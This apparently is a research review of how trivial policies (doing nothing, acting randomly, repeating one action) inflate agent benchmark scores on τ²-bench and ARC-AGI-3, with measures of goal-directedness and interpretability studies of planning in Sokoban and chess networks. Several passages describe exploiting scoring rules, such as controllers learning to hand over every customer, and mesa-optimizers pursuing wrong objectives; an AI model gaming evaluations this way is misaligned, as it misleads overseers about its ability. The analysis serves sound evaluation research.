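Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, published its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a month before the checklist appeared, so its design was not a response to the checklist. The new benchmark adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through some steps. A program assembles these tasks from smaller parts whose results it can verify. Many involve troubleshooting, and an agent that does nothing would presumably fail these because the fault would remain.

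The airline and retail domains remain. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), passing their tasks requires that the database be correct and that the agent have told the customer all the required information. A silent agent fails the second condition only in tasks that require some information. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest release contains more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, which originally numbered 165 in total. Someone would have to run the idle agent again to find out how much these fixes lowered its score.

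*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows how the rules for ending an episode can also favour inaction. It trained controllers to decide whether an agent should act or hand the customer over to someone else. On τ²-bench, the controllers chose a handover at all 6,771 decisions in the evaluation. The paper traces this result, which looked like a failure to learn, to the scoring. The evaluator scores a conversation only if the agent or the customer ended it. A handover ends the conversation automatically, while the other actions do not, so the training labels favoured handing over. The paper considers the whole evaluation uninterpretable, so the result doesn't show how many τ²-bench tasks an agent could pass by handing over every customer.

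### If inaction passes 30 tasks out of 100

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 start in the correct final state, and the other 70 require the agent to change something. An agent that does nothing scores 30%. The table shows how many of those 70 tasks an agent may have solved, given its total score.

| Total score | Fewest action tasks solved | Most action tasks solved | Possible success rate on action tasks |
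|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 30 | 0% to 43% |
| 45% | 15 | 45 | 21% to 64% |
| 80% | 50 | 70 | 71% to 100% |

A score of 30% could come from an agent that did nothing, or from one that solved 30 action tasks but wrongly changed something in every task where it should have changed nothing. These two agents would be very different to work with.

The agent that scored 45% must have solved at least 15 action tasks, so it is doing something useful. But an agent that scored 40% could still be much better at action tasks. If the first agent passed all 30 inaction tasks and the second passed none, the first solved 15 action tasks and the second solved 40.

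A score of 80% is good evidence of ability, since subtracting the idle agent's 30 points shows that the agent must have solved at least 50 action tasks. But it may have passed only 10 of the 30 inaction tasks, which would make it a risky choice for a company that doesn't want to refund non-refundable tickets. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would remove the uncertainty.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

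One could defend τ-bench on the grounds that knowing when not to act is a real skill. Customers ask for things the rules forbid, and an agent that always says yes can do more harm than one that does nothing. GPT-4o fails some of the refusal tasks, which suggests that the skill isn't trivial for a model meant to help. Without these tasks, an agent that granted every request would score higher than it should.

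This is a good reason to keep refusal tasks, but a considered refusal and silence still leave the same final state. A better test pairs each refusal task with a task that requires action. The customer's request is worded identically in both versions, but the ticket is refundable in only one. The agent has to look up the ticket to find out which version it is in, and it earns a point only if it handles both correctly.

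An idle agent passes half of the individual tasks and none of the pairs. So does an agent that grants every request. An agent that ignores the ticket and refuses with probability q passes a pair with probability at most

q · (1 − q),

which is never more than 1/4. To do better, the agent has to base its decision on the ticket. In the imaginary benchmark above, a developer could pair each of the 30 inaction tasks with an action task written to match. The idle agent would still score 30% overall but 0 out of 30 on the pairs.

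Another approach is to examine what the agent did before it declined to act. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces SafeActBench, which gives credit for "investigated non-action". To earn it, the agent must look up information relevant to the task and then hold back because the evidence doesn't support acting, so an agent that does nothing at all gets no credit. An agent that looks up every ticket and then refuses every request might still get credit, since it would have done the required investigation, but the paired tasks would catch it.

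The same problem can arise partway through a task. In some EgoUseBench tasks, the agent then receives new images and should keep its original choice. The paper acknowledges that the score alone doesn't show whether the agent used the new images or ignored them. A matching task in which the images call for a different choice would help here too.

### Guarding against random play in ARC-AGI-3

An agent that does nothing scores zero if the starting state never counts as success. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, an agent earns points only by completing levels. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to seven kinds of action, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It can't complete a level by doing nothing, but it might complete one by luck if it acts.

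*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation tested for this. An automatic player made up to 50,000 random moves in each game to check that no level could be beaten by accident. In a longer run, it made 1,000,000 moves to check that levels after the first remained unbeaten. The developers also mapped the states a player can reach, which let them calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. They accepted a level only if that chance was no more than 1 in 10,000. This threshold equals about 13 bits of selection, compared with about 5 for CartPole.

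The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play sometimes beats it. In the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355. The scoring rule keeps such lucky wins from counting for much. If the human reference player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The official evaluation stops an agent that uses more than five times as many actions as the human on a level.

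An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game would therefore score at most 1/15, or 6.7%. If it needed five times as many actions as the human, it would score 0.04/15, or about 0.27%. Random play wouldn't complete every first level that quickly, so its score should be lower. When the benchmark came out, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so a few lucky first-level wins could have changed how they compared. Scores well above 7% would require progress on later levels.

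Search was more likely to do well on an earlier preview of the benchmark because the preview ranked agents mainly by levels completed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) compared several agents on the preview's six games, with 4,000 actions per game. On the three private games, random play completed 6 levels, while an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write programs completed 5.

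Their own agent was not trained. It divided each image into coloured regions, kept a map of the states it had seen, and tried actions it had not yet tested, starting with clicks on regions that looked like buttons. When it had tried every action in a state, it took the shortest known route to a state with untested actions. With 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19 levels across all six games. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. This method worked because the games are deterministic.

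The two leading entries in the preview competition, which scored 12.58% and 6.71%, also relied on search. The better one trained a network to predict which actions would change the image. The final version heavily penalizes this kind of exploration because its scoring squares efficiency.

In a deterministic game, a player can also repeat the actions from a good game, as the Brute did in Atari. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by repeating recorded human actions. The foundation cites this program to explain why it doesn't report scores for the public games, and it tests models on games they have not seen.

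Testing with random play does not rule out every trivial policy, because a fixed action can succeed where random play fails, as in Freeway. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that something similar happens in ARC-AGI-3. His random agent won none of the 25 public games in 200 actions per game, but he reports that repeating one action 50 to 200 times wins eight of them. The probability that a random player choosing among seven actions repeats a given action 50 times in a row is about 10⁻⁴², so a million random moves would almost certainly miss such a solution.

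Liew's claim about repeated actions needs independent confirmation. He also reports that a single action wins ten of the games outright, which is hard to believe when each game is supposed to have at least six levels. In 18 of the games, he found a software fault that registers a win after a malformed click, which may account for many of the one-step wins. Developers could check the claim by running every fixed action through every level, as Bellemare and colleagues did for Atari in 2012.

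## How much of a score is due to the policy?

Trivial policies can also help to estimate how much of a trained policy's score is due to the policy. One keeps the environment as it is, replaces the trained policy with a baseline policy and compares the returns:

contribution of π = J(π, E) − J(π₀, E),

where J is the expected return, E the environment, π the trained policy and π₀ the baseline. If a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley by itself, a policy that pushes it there contributes nothing compared with taking no action.

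The share of a score that is due to the policy depends on the baseline. A humanoid that scores 6,000 beats one that stands still by 1,000 points, or 17% of its score. A humanoid that collapses at the start scores perhaps 170, and against that baseline the margin is 5,830 points, or 97%. The second margin is larger because it includes the points earned by balancing as well as those that walking adds.

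### Why the shares need not add up

If the policy contributes 17% of a score, we can check whether the environment contributes the other 83% only by replacing the environment as well. The table does this for two imaginary tasks. In one, a ball has to reach a target, and either a slope or a robot can bring it there. In the other, a boat has to reach a harbour, which takes both wind and steering.

| Task | Neither | Environment only (slope or wind) | Policy only (robot or steering) | Both |
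|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the ball task, removing only the robot or only the slope leaves the score unchanged, so their contributions add up to 0% of the score. In the boat task, removing either the wind or the steering loses all 100 points, so their contributions add up to 200%. The contributions add up to 100% only if the policy has the same effect with and without the slope or wind.

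The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts could be added. It gives policy and environment 50 points each in both tasks, even though the policy is unnecessary in one and indispensable in the other. Reporting the difference in points from a named baseline is more informative.

### What each baseline controls for

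| Baseline | What subtracting its score removes | What can still inflate the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Points the environment gives to an idle agent | Points that almost any activity would earn |
| Random actions | Points from undirected activity | Points from simply holding one action |
| Best fixed action | Points from a good constant habit | Points from a memorized sequence |
| Best open-loop sequence | Everything achievable without observations | Nothing that a policy could get without observations |

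In Freeway, DQN's advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Without sticky actions, DQN scored 32.2, which is about 32 points more than random play and about 11 points more than holding the joystick up. It has no advantage over the best open-loop sequence, because replaying the actions from DQN's best game would score at least as well.

The last baseline is the strictest, but usually nobody knows the best sequence. A search can only find a good one, so the policy's score minus that sequence's score is an upper limit on what observations add. The Brute's failure in Freeway showed that this limit can be far too high. The best fixed action is much easier to find, since one can try every action when there are only a few.

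A baseline can also be too strict for this purpose. A policy that scores the same as the baseline may still use its observations, as DQN's scores with sticky actions showed.

### Random play as a zero point

Human-normalized scores use random play as their zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, considered random play as a reference for a different purpose and rejected it. They wanted to distinguish catastrophic results of deploying an AI agent from merely disappointing ones, and they use two reference values:

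- The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent.
- The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks.

Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ (1 − η) · baseline value + η · orthogonal value.

A result qualifies at η = 0 if it is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 only if it is as bad as losing everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

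Marklund and colleagues consider random actions unsuitable for setting either the baseline value or the orthogonal value, because the result could be close to either one, depending on the environment. An agent that acts at random in Minecraft would hardly change the world, so its value would be slightly below the baseline value. In an environment where random actions do great damage, its value could be close to the orthogonal value.

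Their argument about catastrophes also applies to benchmark scores. Random play comes close to the professional tester in Video Pinball, earns nothing in Freeway and loses nearly every point in Tennis. A normalized score of zero therefore means respectable play in Video Pinball but the worst possible play in Freeway.

Using no agent as the reference avoids this problem but includes the value of the starting state in the score. In a small grid world, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state the world is already in, and 3.7 from people continuing to improve it. An idle agent would look excellent on a scale that starts at the orthogonal value, much as it did in the airline tasks that began in the correct state. For a simulated robot, it isn't clear what having no agent would mean, since the body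 is there in any case, so one has to choose a substitute such as zero torque.

### Benchmarks with a known optimum

An upper reference score is harder to find than a lower one. Human scores can be far below what is possible, and nobody knows the highest possible return on most benchmarks. Listing every state to find it, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, works only for short, deterministic tasks.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, work backwards instead. They choose the lowest cost that any policy should be able to achieve from each state, then construct an environment in which exactly that is true. (Cost is negative reward, so lower is better.)

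For example, suppose a cart at position s on a line should get to position 0. Each step costs 1.5s² + a², where a is the action, and moves the cart to f(s) + a. The weight of a cost halves with each step into the future. The designer has to find an f that makes the lowest possible total cost from s equal to 2s².

1. After action a, the lowest remaining cost is 2(f(s) + a)², which the discount halves to (f(s) + a)².
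2. The best action minimizes a² + (f(s) + a)². The minimum is at a = −f(s)/2, where the sum equals f(s)²/2.
3. The total therefore has to satisfy 2s² = 1.5s² + f(s)²/2, which gives f(s) = s.

In this environment the best policy is to move halfway to zero at every step. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs each move, the lowest cost rises by 2σ², but the best action stays the same.

A score is easy to interpret once both references are known. Without noise, the lowest possible cost for a cart that starts at position 10 is 200. If the cart never moves, its cost is 150 + 75 + 37.5 + …, or 300. A learner with a cost of 220 therefore has an optimality gap of 20 and has achieved 80% of the possible improvement over inaction.

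Ibrahim and colleagues use the same principle to build simulated vehicles whose controls act with a delay and robot arms with several joints. A program checks each environment numerically and runs the optimal policy to check that the simulation stays stable. When they compare algorithms, they give each one the same random numbers so that luck affects them all alike.

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks where the best policy switches abruptly and to tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. In the partial-state tasks, an optimum calculated from the full state would be an unfair reference, because no learner could reach it. The paper instead calculates the optimum for a policy with the same information as the learner, and attributes the remaining difference from the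 full-state optimum to the missing information.

These environments can't be used to find the missing optimum for the humanoid or Atari, because the designer has to build the task around the solution. A lower reference is still necessary even when the optimum is known. If the cart starts at position 0 and there is no noise, never moving is optimal, so an idle policy has a gap of zero from the optimum.

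One can also set the upper reference at the best result an agent is capable of. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first measures the abilities a task requires, such as how accurately a model can measure blocks. It then estimates how high a tower the model could build with those abilities. A model that builds a tower that high scores 1, and uniformly random actions score 0. The paper calls this score goal-directedness because it is meant to measure how fully a model uses its abilities, separately from how strong those abilities are. But where one action is always best, a policy that always takes that action also scores 1.

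### Agent or device?

Two other measures of goal-directedness are based on the actions themselves. Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a sequence of actions. A device reacts to its inputs by some rule. An agent usually takes a best action for some goal. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

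P(agent | actions) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device),

where each L is the probability of the observed actions under that explanation, averaged over all the agents or devices it allows.

They tested this in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four possible agents, one for each balloon, and each takes a non-optimal action at some unknown rate. A device chooses among the four directions with probabilities that depend on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. The table gives −ln L for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

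| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 100% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

Now suppose that the system always moves right, and one balloon lies far to the right with only empty cells in between. The other three lie in other directions, so their contribution is negligible. After T steps,

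L_agent ≈ 1/4 · 1/(T + 1).

The 1/4 is the prior weight of the correct balloon, and 1/(T + 1) is the average probability of T best actions in a row over all slip rates. If we treat every step as the same situation for the device,

L_device = 6 / ((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)),

which is the average over all ways to divide the probability among four directions. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore (T + 2)(T + 3) / 24. After 20 steps they are about 21 to 1, or 95%, and after 100 steps the probability is 99.8%. A policy that ignores its inputs thus gets a very high score.

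It does so because the device explanation spreads its prior weight over so many rules that "always move right" gets little of it. Suppose we give half of that weight to rules that always choose one direction, apart from occasional slips. These rules add 1/8 · 1/(T + 1) to L_device, and the probability of an agent after 20 steps falls to 66%. That probability never exceeds two thirds, however long the system keeps moving right, because the two explanations now predict the same thing.

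Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the observer's assumptions. They also propose a more general prior that favours devices with short programs. Under that prior, a fixed action should be a good explanation.

Changing the environment can help separate the explanations. Suppose somebody moves the balloon to the far left after 20 steps, and the system keeps moving right for another 20. No balloon explains all 40 moves, and even with the original prior, the probability that the system is an agent falls below one in a billion.

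### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal is expressed as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.

An imperfect policy can also pursue a goal, so they need a prediction for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the policy that reaches it with the most randomness, or maximum entropy. For a single decision it has the form

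π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · U(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions b. With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. For tasks with several steps, the same formula applies with an estimate of future utility in place of U. The measure, MEG for short, is then

MEG(π) = max_β E[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ],

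where A is the number of actions and the average is over episodes played by the policy π. The first logarithm shows how well the goal predicts each action, and the second how well random choice does.

In their main example, a mouse observes whether there is cheese to its left or its right, then moves one way. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives 80%, and

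MEG = 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum score, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely optimal policy always gets the maximum score, and that a uniformly random policy scores zero, as does any policy whose actions can't affect the utility. So the ball that rolls to the bottom of the valley whatever the agent does is no evidence of goal-directedness.

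The score also tends to fall when a goal is easy to reach, because success shows less about any one policy when many policies do well. In a grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the optimal policies had calculated scores of 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for goals of one, two, three and four squares, respectively.

None of this detects a constant policy if one action is always best. The next table compares a mouse that always goes right with one that follows the smell of the cheese, for different cheese positions.

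| Cheese on the right | Always goes right: finds cheese | Always goes right: MEG | Follows the smell: MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of episodes | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is always on the right, the constant policy gets the maximum score and one can't tell the two mice apart. Varying the cheese's position exposes the constant policy, because its score falls as the position becomes less predictable and reaches zero when both sides are equally likely. Always putting the cheese on the left doesn't help, because a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give policies that avoid the cheese a negative score.

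Longer tasks make the problem worse. If there are four actions and moving right is the only best one for 20 steps, the policy that always moves right scores 20 · ln 4 ≈ 27.7 nats, or 40 bits. A player who picks each action at random would make those 20 moves about once in a trillion attempts. But a player who picks one action at random and repeats it would make them once in four attempts, which is 2 bits. MEG measures distance from random actions, so it has the same weakness as any score that sets random play at zero.

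A simpler measure is how often an agent takes an optimal action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this measure for a language model that moves through grids. The model's accuracy fell steadily with its distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, and its behaviour was further from optimal on larger grids with more obstacles. The score therefore depends on which grids the tester includes, and the constant policy would again score 100% in a corridor.

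### Which goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine three changes to a grid containing a mouse and cheese: removing the cheese, replacing the mouse with a stone, and replacing the cheese with a black hole that pulls in the mouse wherever it goes. In each case, random and optimal behaviour lead to the same result. MEG is zero when actions have no effect on the utility, but they point out that zero is then also the highest possible score. They add that the black hole is a harder case, because the score depends on how one models the mouse's influence on the outcome.

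This is less of a problem for benchmarks than it sounds. If the policy doesn't affect the return, the return can't be evidence about the policy, so a score of zero is sensible.

Their other, more serious objection is that the same behaviour can fit many goals, such as eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese or no longer being hungry. If the cheese is always at the right-hand wall, a mouse that always goes right may be after the cheese, the wall or nothing at all. MacDermott and colleagues accept a version of this point. If the goal may refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy has the maximum score, because its goal could be to take exactly the actions it takes.

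Even a well-chosen goal and a high score wouldn't show how the policy works. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well without the program's search through future moves, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

### What disturbances add

Return and MEG both measure a policy only in the episodes it played. Claim (b), that the outcome occurs despite disturbances, also covers situations that never came up. The table shows how the two mice cope with some disturbances in a long corridor where the cheese is some way to the right.

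| Disturbance | Always goes right | Follows the smell |
|---|---|---|
| Push the mouse back to the left | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese |
| Carry the mouse past the cheese | Misses it | Reaches the cheese |
| Move the cheese to the far left | Misses it | Reaches the cheese |
| Block the mouse's nose | Reaches the cheese | Probably misses it |

The constant policy passes two of the four tests, so it is robust to some disturbances. The mouse still reaches the cheese after any push that leaves the cheese on its right, and within those limits the mouse and the corridor form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The mouse that follows the smell can handle more changes of position, but it needs a working nose. A claim of type (b) is therefore incomplete unless it names the disturbances. Testing with sticky actions alone would not have distinguished these mice.

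Baseline substitution is useful here too. If a robot regains its rhythm after a push, one can give the same push to a robot with a baseline policy. If that robot also recovers, its body may be restoring the rhythm, as with the oscillators, and the first robot's recovery is not evidence that its policy corrects errors.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish real goals from ones that only fit the usual episodes, but leave this for future work. They cite an earlier proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who call a system an agent if it adapts when its environment starts to work differently. A mouse that always goes right doesn't adapt when the cheese moves to the left. Retraining it with the cheese on the left would teach it to always go left, but the training algorithm would have done the adapting.

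## When is there evidence that a policy itself searches or plans?

People who infer from a benchmark score that a policy optimizes usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The task is hard.
2. The policy scores well on it.
3. Only a policy that searches for good actions could score well on such a hard task.
4. Therefore, the policy searches for good actions.

The argument is valid, but its premise that only a searching policy could score well is false for several popular tasks. A policy that always takes the same action crosses the road 21 times in Freeway, a memorized list of actions beat DQN in Asterix, and a policy consisting of a single matrix scored 11,600 on the humanoid task. None of these policies compares alternatives while it runs.

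These counterexamples don't show that trained networks contain no search on the same tasks. If somebody trained TreeQN, the agent with a built-in search tree, on Freeway and it learned to hold the joystick up, it would still search its tree before every move. A high score changes the odds that a policy searches according to Bayes' rule:

odds after the score = odds before × P(high score | search) / P(high score | no search).

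Suppose one in ten of the networks a training method produces contains a search, and 90% of those score well. If 90% of the others also score well, a high-scoring network still has a 10% chance of containing a search. If only 9% of the others do, that chance rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.081) ≈ 53%. A trivial policy with a high score proves that success without search is possible, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such a policy.

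*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives three reasons to expect search in capable systems. A search procedure can be much more compact than a table of responses, it can handle varied environments, and some tasks benefit from planning. These reasons are weak for the hopper, where a policy with 33 numbers is enough and every episode starts in nearly the same position. They are more convincing for a puzzle game with hundreds of thousands of levels. But they only concern what training is likely to produce, so one still has to check whether a particular trained policy searches.

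### Three views of what counts as optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it runs an internal search. The main argument for this definition is that two policies can act identically in every test but differently in a new situation. A policy that stores good responses may have none that fits the new situation, while one that searches can still pursue its objective competently, which is dangerous if the objective is wrong.

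Flint's definition of optimization in *The ground of optimization* depends on whether the policy and environment together reach a target despite disturbances. One argument for this definition is that people mostly care about outcomes. A robot that gets up after every push is equally hard to keep down whether or not it compares plans.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system's goal is whichever goal best predicts its behaviour. In one of his examples, hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its program, but a good player often can by working out the best move. We also attribute goals to other people without examining their brains, so it seems arbitrary to demand that we examine a machine's internals first.

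The table shows what each view implies for a policy that always wins with one fixed action and for a linear controller that recovers from pushes.

| View | Fixed action that always wins | Linear controller that recovers from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Not an optimizer | Not an optimizer |
| Behaviour under disturbance | Part of an optimizing system if it still wins after disturbances | Part of an optimizing system, for pushes within its limits |
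| Intentional stance | A goal adds nothing to "it always does this" | A goal of staying upright helps to predict it |

In Freeway, cars knock the chicken back and it still gets across, so Flint's definition may apply to the game and the fixed action together. Under the intentional stance, the answer for the linear controller depends on the observer. Someone who doesn't know the matrix can predict that the robot will regain its balance, while someone who does know it can calculate every torque without mentioning a goal.

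Each of the three views is useful for a different question. Claim (c), that the policy itself searches for good actions, uses the first view, so testing it directly requires looking inside the policy.

### Reading a plan out of a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network's training was model-free, meaning it was given no simulator of the game and no planning procedure.

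The network, called DRC, has three layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board, which it updates three times before each move. After 250 million steps of training, the network solved 97.3% of new levels. That score could come from planning or from many learned rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They guessed that the network stores two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either fact can also be "never" instead of a direction.

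To test this guess, the researchers trained linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers for one square, multiplies them by weights and picks one of the five possible answers. It has only 160 weights, so it can't compute much by itself. The researchers also trained probes on the picture of the board to see how much a probe could predict without the network.

The table shows macro F1 scores for the second layer. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed and false detections, and counts all five answers equally.

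| Squares the probe uses | Box pushes, from network | Box pushes, from board | Agent's steps, from network | Agent's steps, from board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The network's memory contains a good forecast of where the boxes and the agent will go. The information about each square is stored mostly at that square, since adding information from neighbouring squares hardly improves the prediction.

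The researchers also tried to decode the agent's actions from one to ten steps ahead. These probes used a layer's whole memory but did only slightly better than probes that used the board. The network apparently stores something more like a map with routes drawn on it than the list of moves that the Brute stored in Atari.

Decoding the map after every update shows that routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the network at first routed two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. The network found a way around a wall that the researchers put across a planned route, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the longer one. These are individual examples on levels that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often the network revises a plan.

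### Editing the plan

A forecast inside a network might not affect what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues edited this one to test whether it did. They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without the edits, the agent takes the short route.

The researchers edited the network's memory by adding the probes' weights to it. They added the weights for "never" at each square on the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at that route's start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

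| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes diverted the agent, but their success varied widely between draws. Edits with the probe weights worked much better, especially in the third layer. After an edit, the decoded map also showed the long route, which suggests that the agent changed its behaviour because its plan had changed.

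### Extra thinking time

If a network builds its plan step by step, it should do better when it has more time before the first move. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to five steps, which gave it up to 15 extra updates. The forecasts became more accurate over these updates, and the agent solved more levels. A linear policy without memory can't benefit from waiting because it always takes the same action when given the same observation.

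They then designed levels to show what the network used the time for. A corridor has a target with a box beside it at the entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward immediately but blocks the corridor, so the level can no longer be solved. The agent has to push the near box out of the way first.

The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively. In several levels with the longest corridor, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the plan for the near box changed once the route reached the entrance. One would expect this from a search that covers a limited distance per update.

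In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without waiting and the vast majority when it waited. Some edits could replace the waiting. For example, when an edit indicated to the network that the agent would step into the corridor, the agent often solved the level immediately.

The policy also began to benefit from waiting in the same period of training when the forecasts became decodable. This is consistent with a common cause, though many abilities improve early in training.

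### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design, trained separately on 10-by-10 boards. They could read its plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high number at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will move that way from there.

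From the network's weights, they worked out how it builds a route:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and mark the first squares of a route, forward from a box and backward from a target.
2. Other weights extend the route by one square at a time. They extend it more strongly straight ahead than around a corner.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, which erases a route that leads nowhere and lets another one develop.
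4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested parts of this account. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on much smaller boards.

They also erased the information the channels had stored from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

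Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer because it has a planning process and something like a learned measure of value. The claim about value is debatable under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the numbers in the channels don't encode the length of a route. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

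A race between routes can reasonably be called a search for the best one, because breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, also explores outward in all directions and stops at the first path that reaches the goal. It is harder to tell whether the network also represents its objective explicitly, because the process favors short routes through the way it runs, not by comparing a stored quantity.

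### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues study the network that proposes moves without the search program. They report that in some positions the network represents future moves when choosing a move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarize the evidence, which comes from 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Suppose the solution is a move, the opponent's reply and a second move. The evidence has three parts:

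- Replacing the network's information about the square where the second move will land, using information from a slightly altered position, has an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
- A part of the network passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this one connection makes the correct first move much less likely.
- A probe can predict the second move from the network's internal signals, with an accuracy of about 90%.

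*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

Sandmann and colleagues then found 8,648 puzzles in which the network computes the right move but plays another. When they converted the signals in its middle layers into moves, the solution appeared there but was gone by the last layer. These puzzles also showed the three kinds of evidence for look-ahead. In 45.6% of the puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate.

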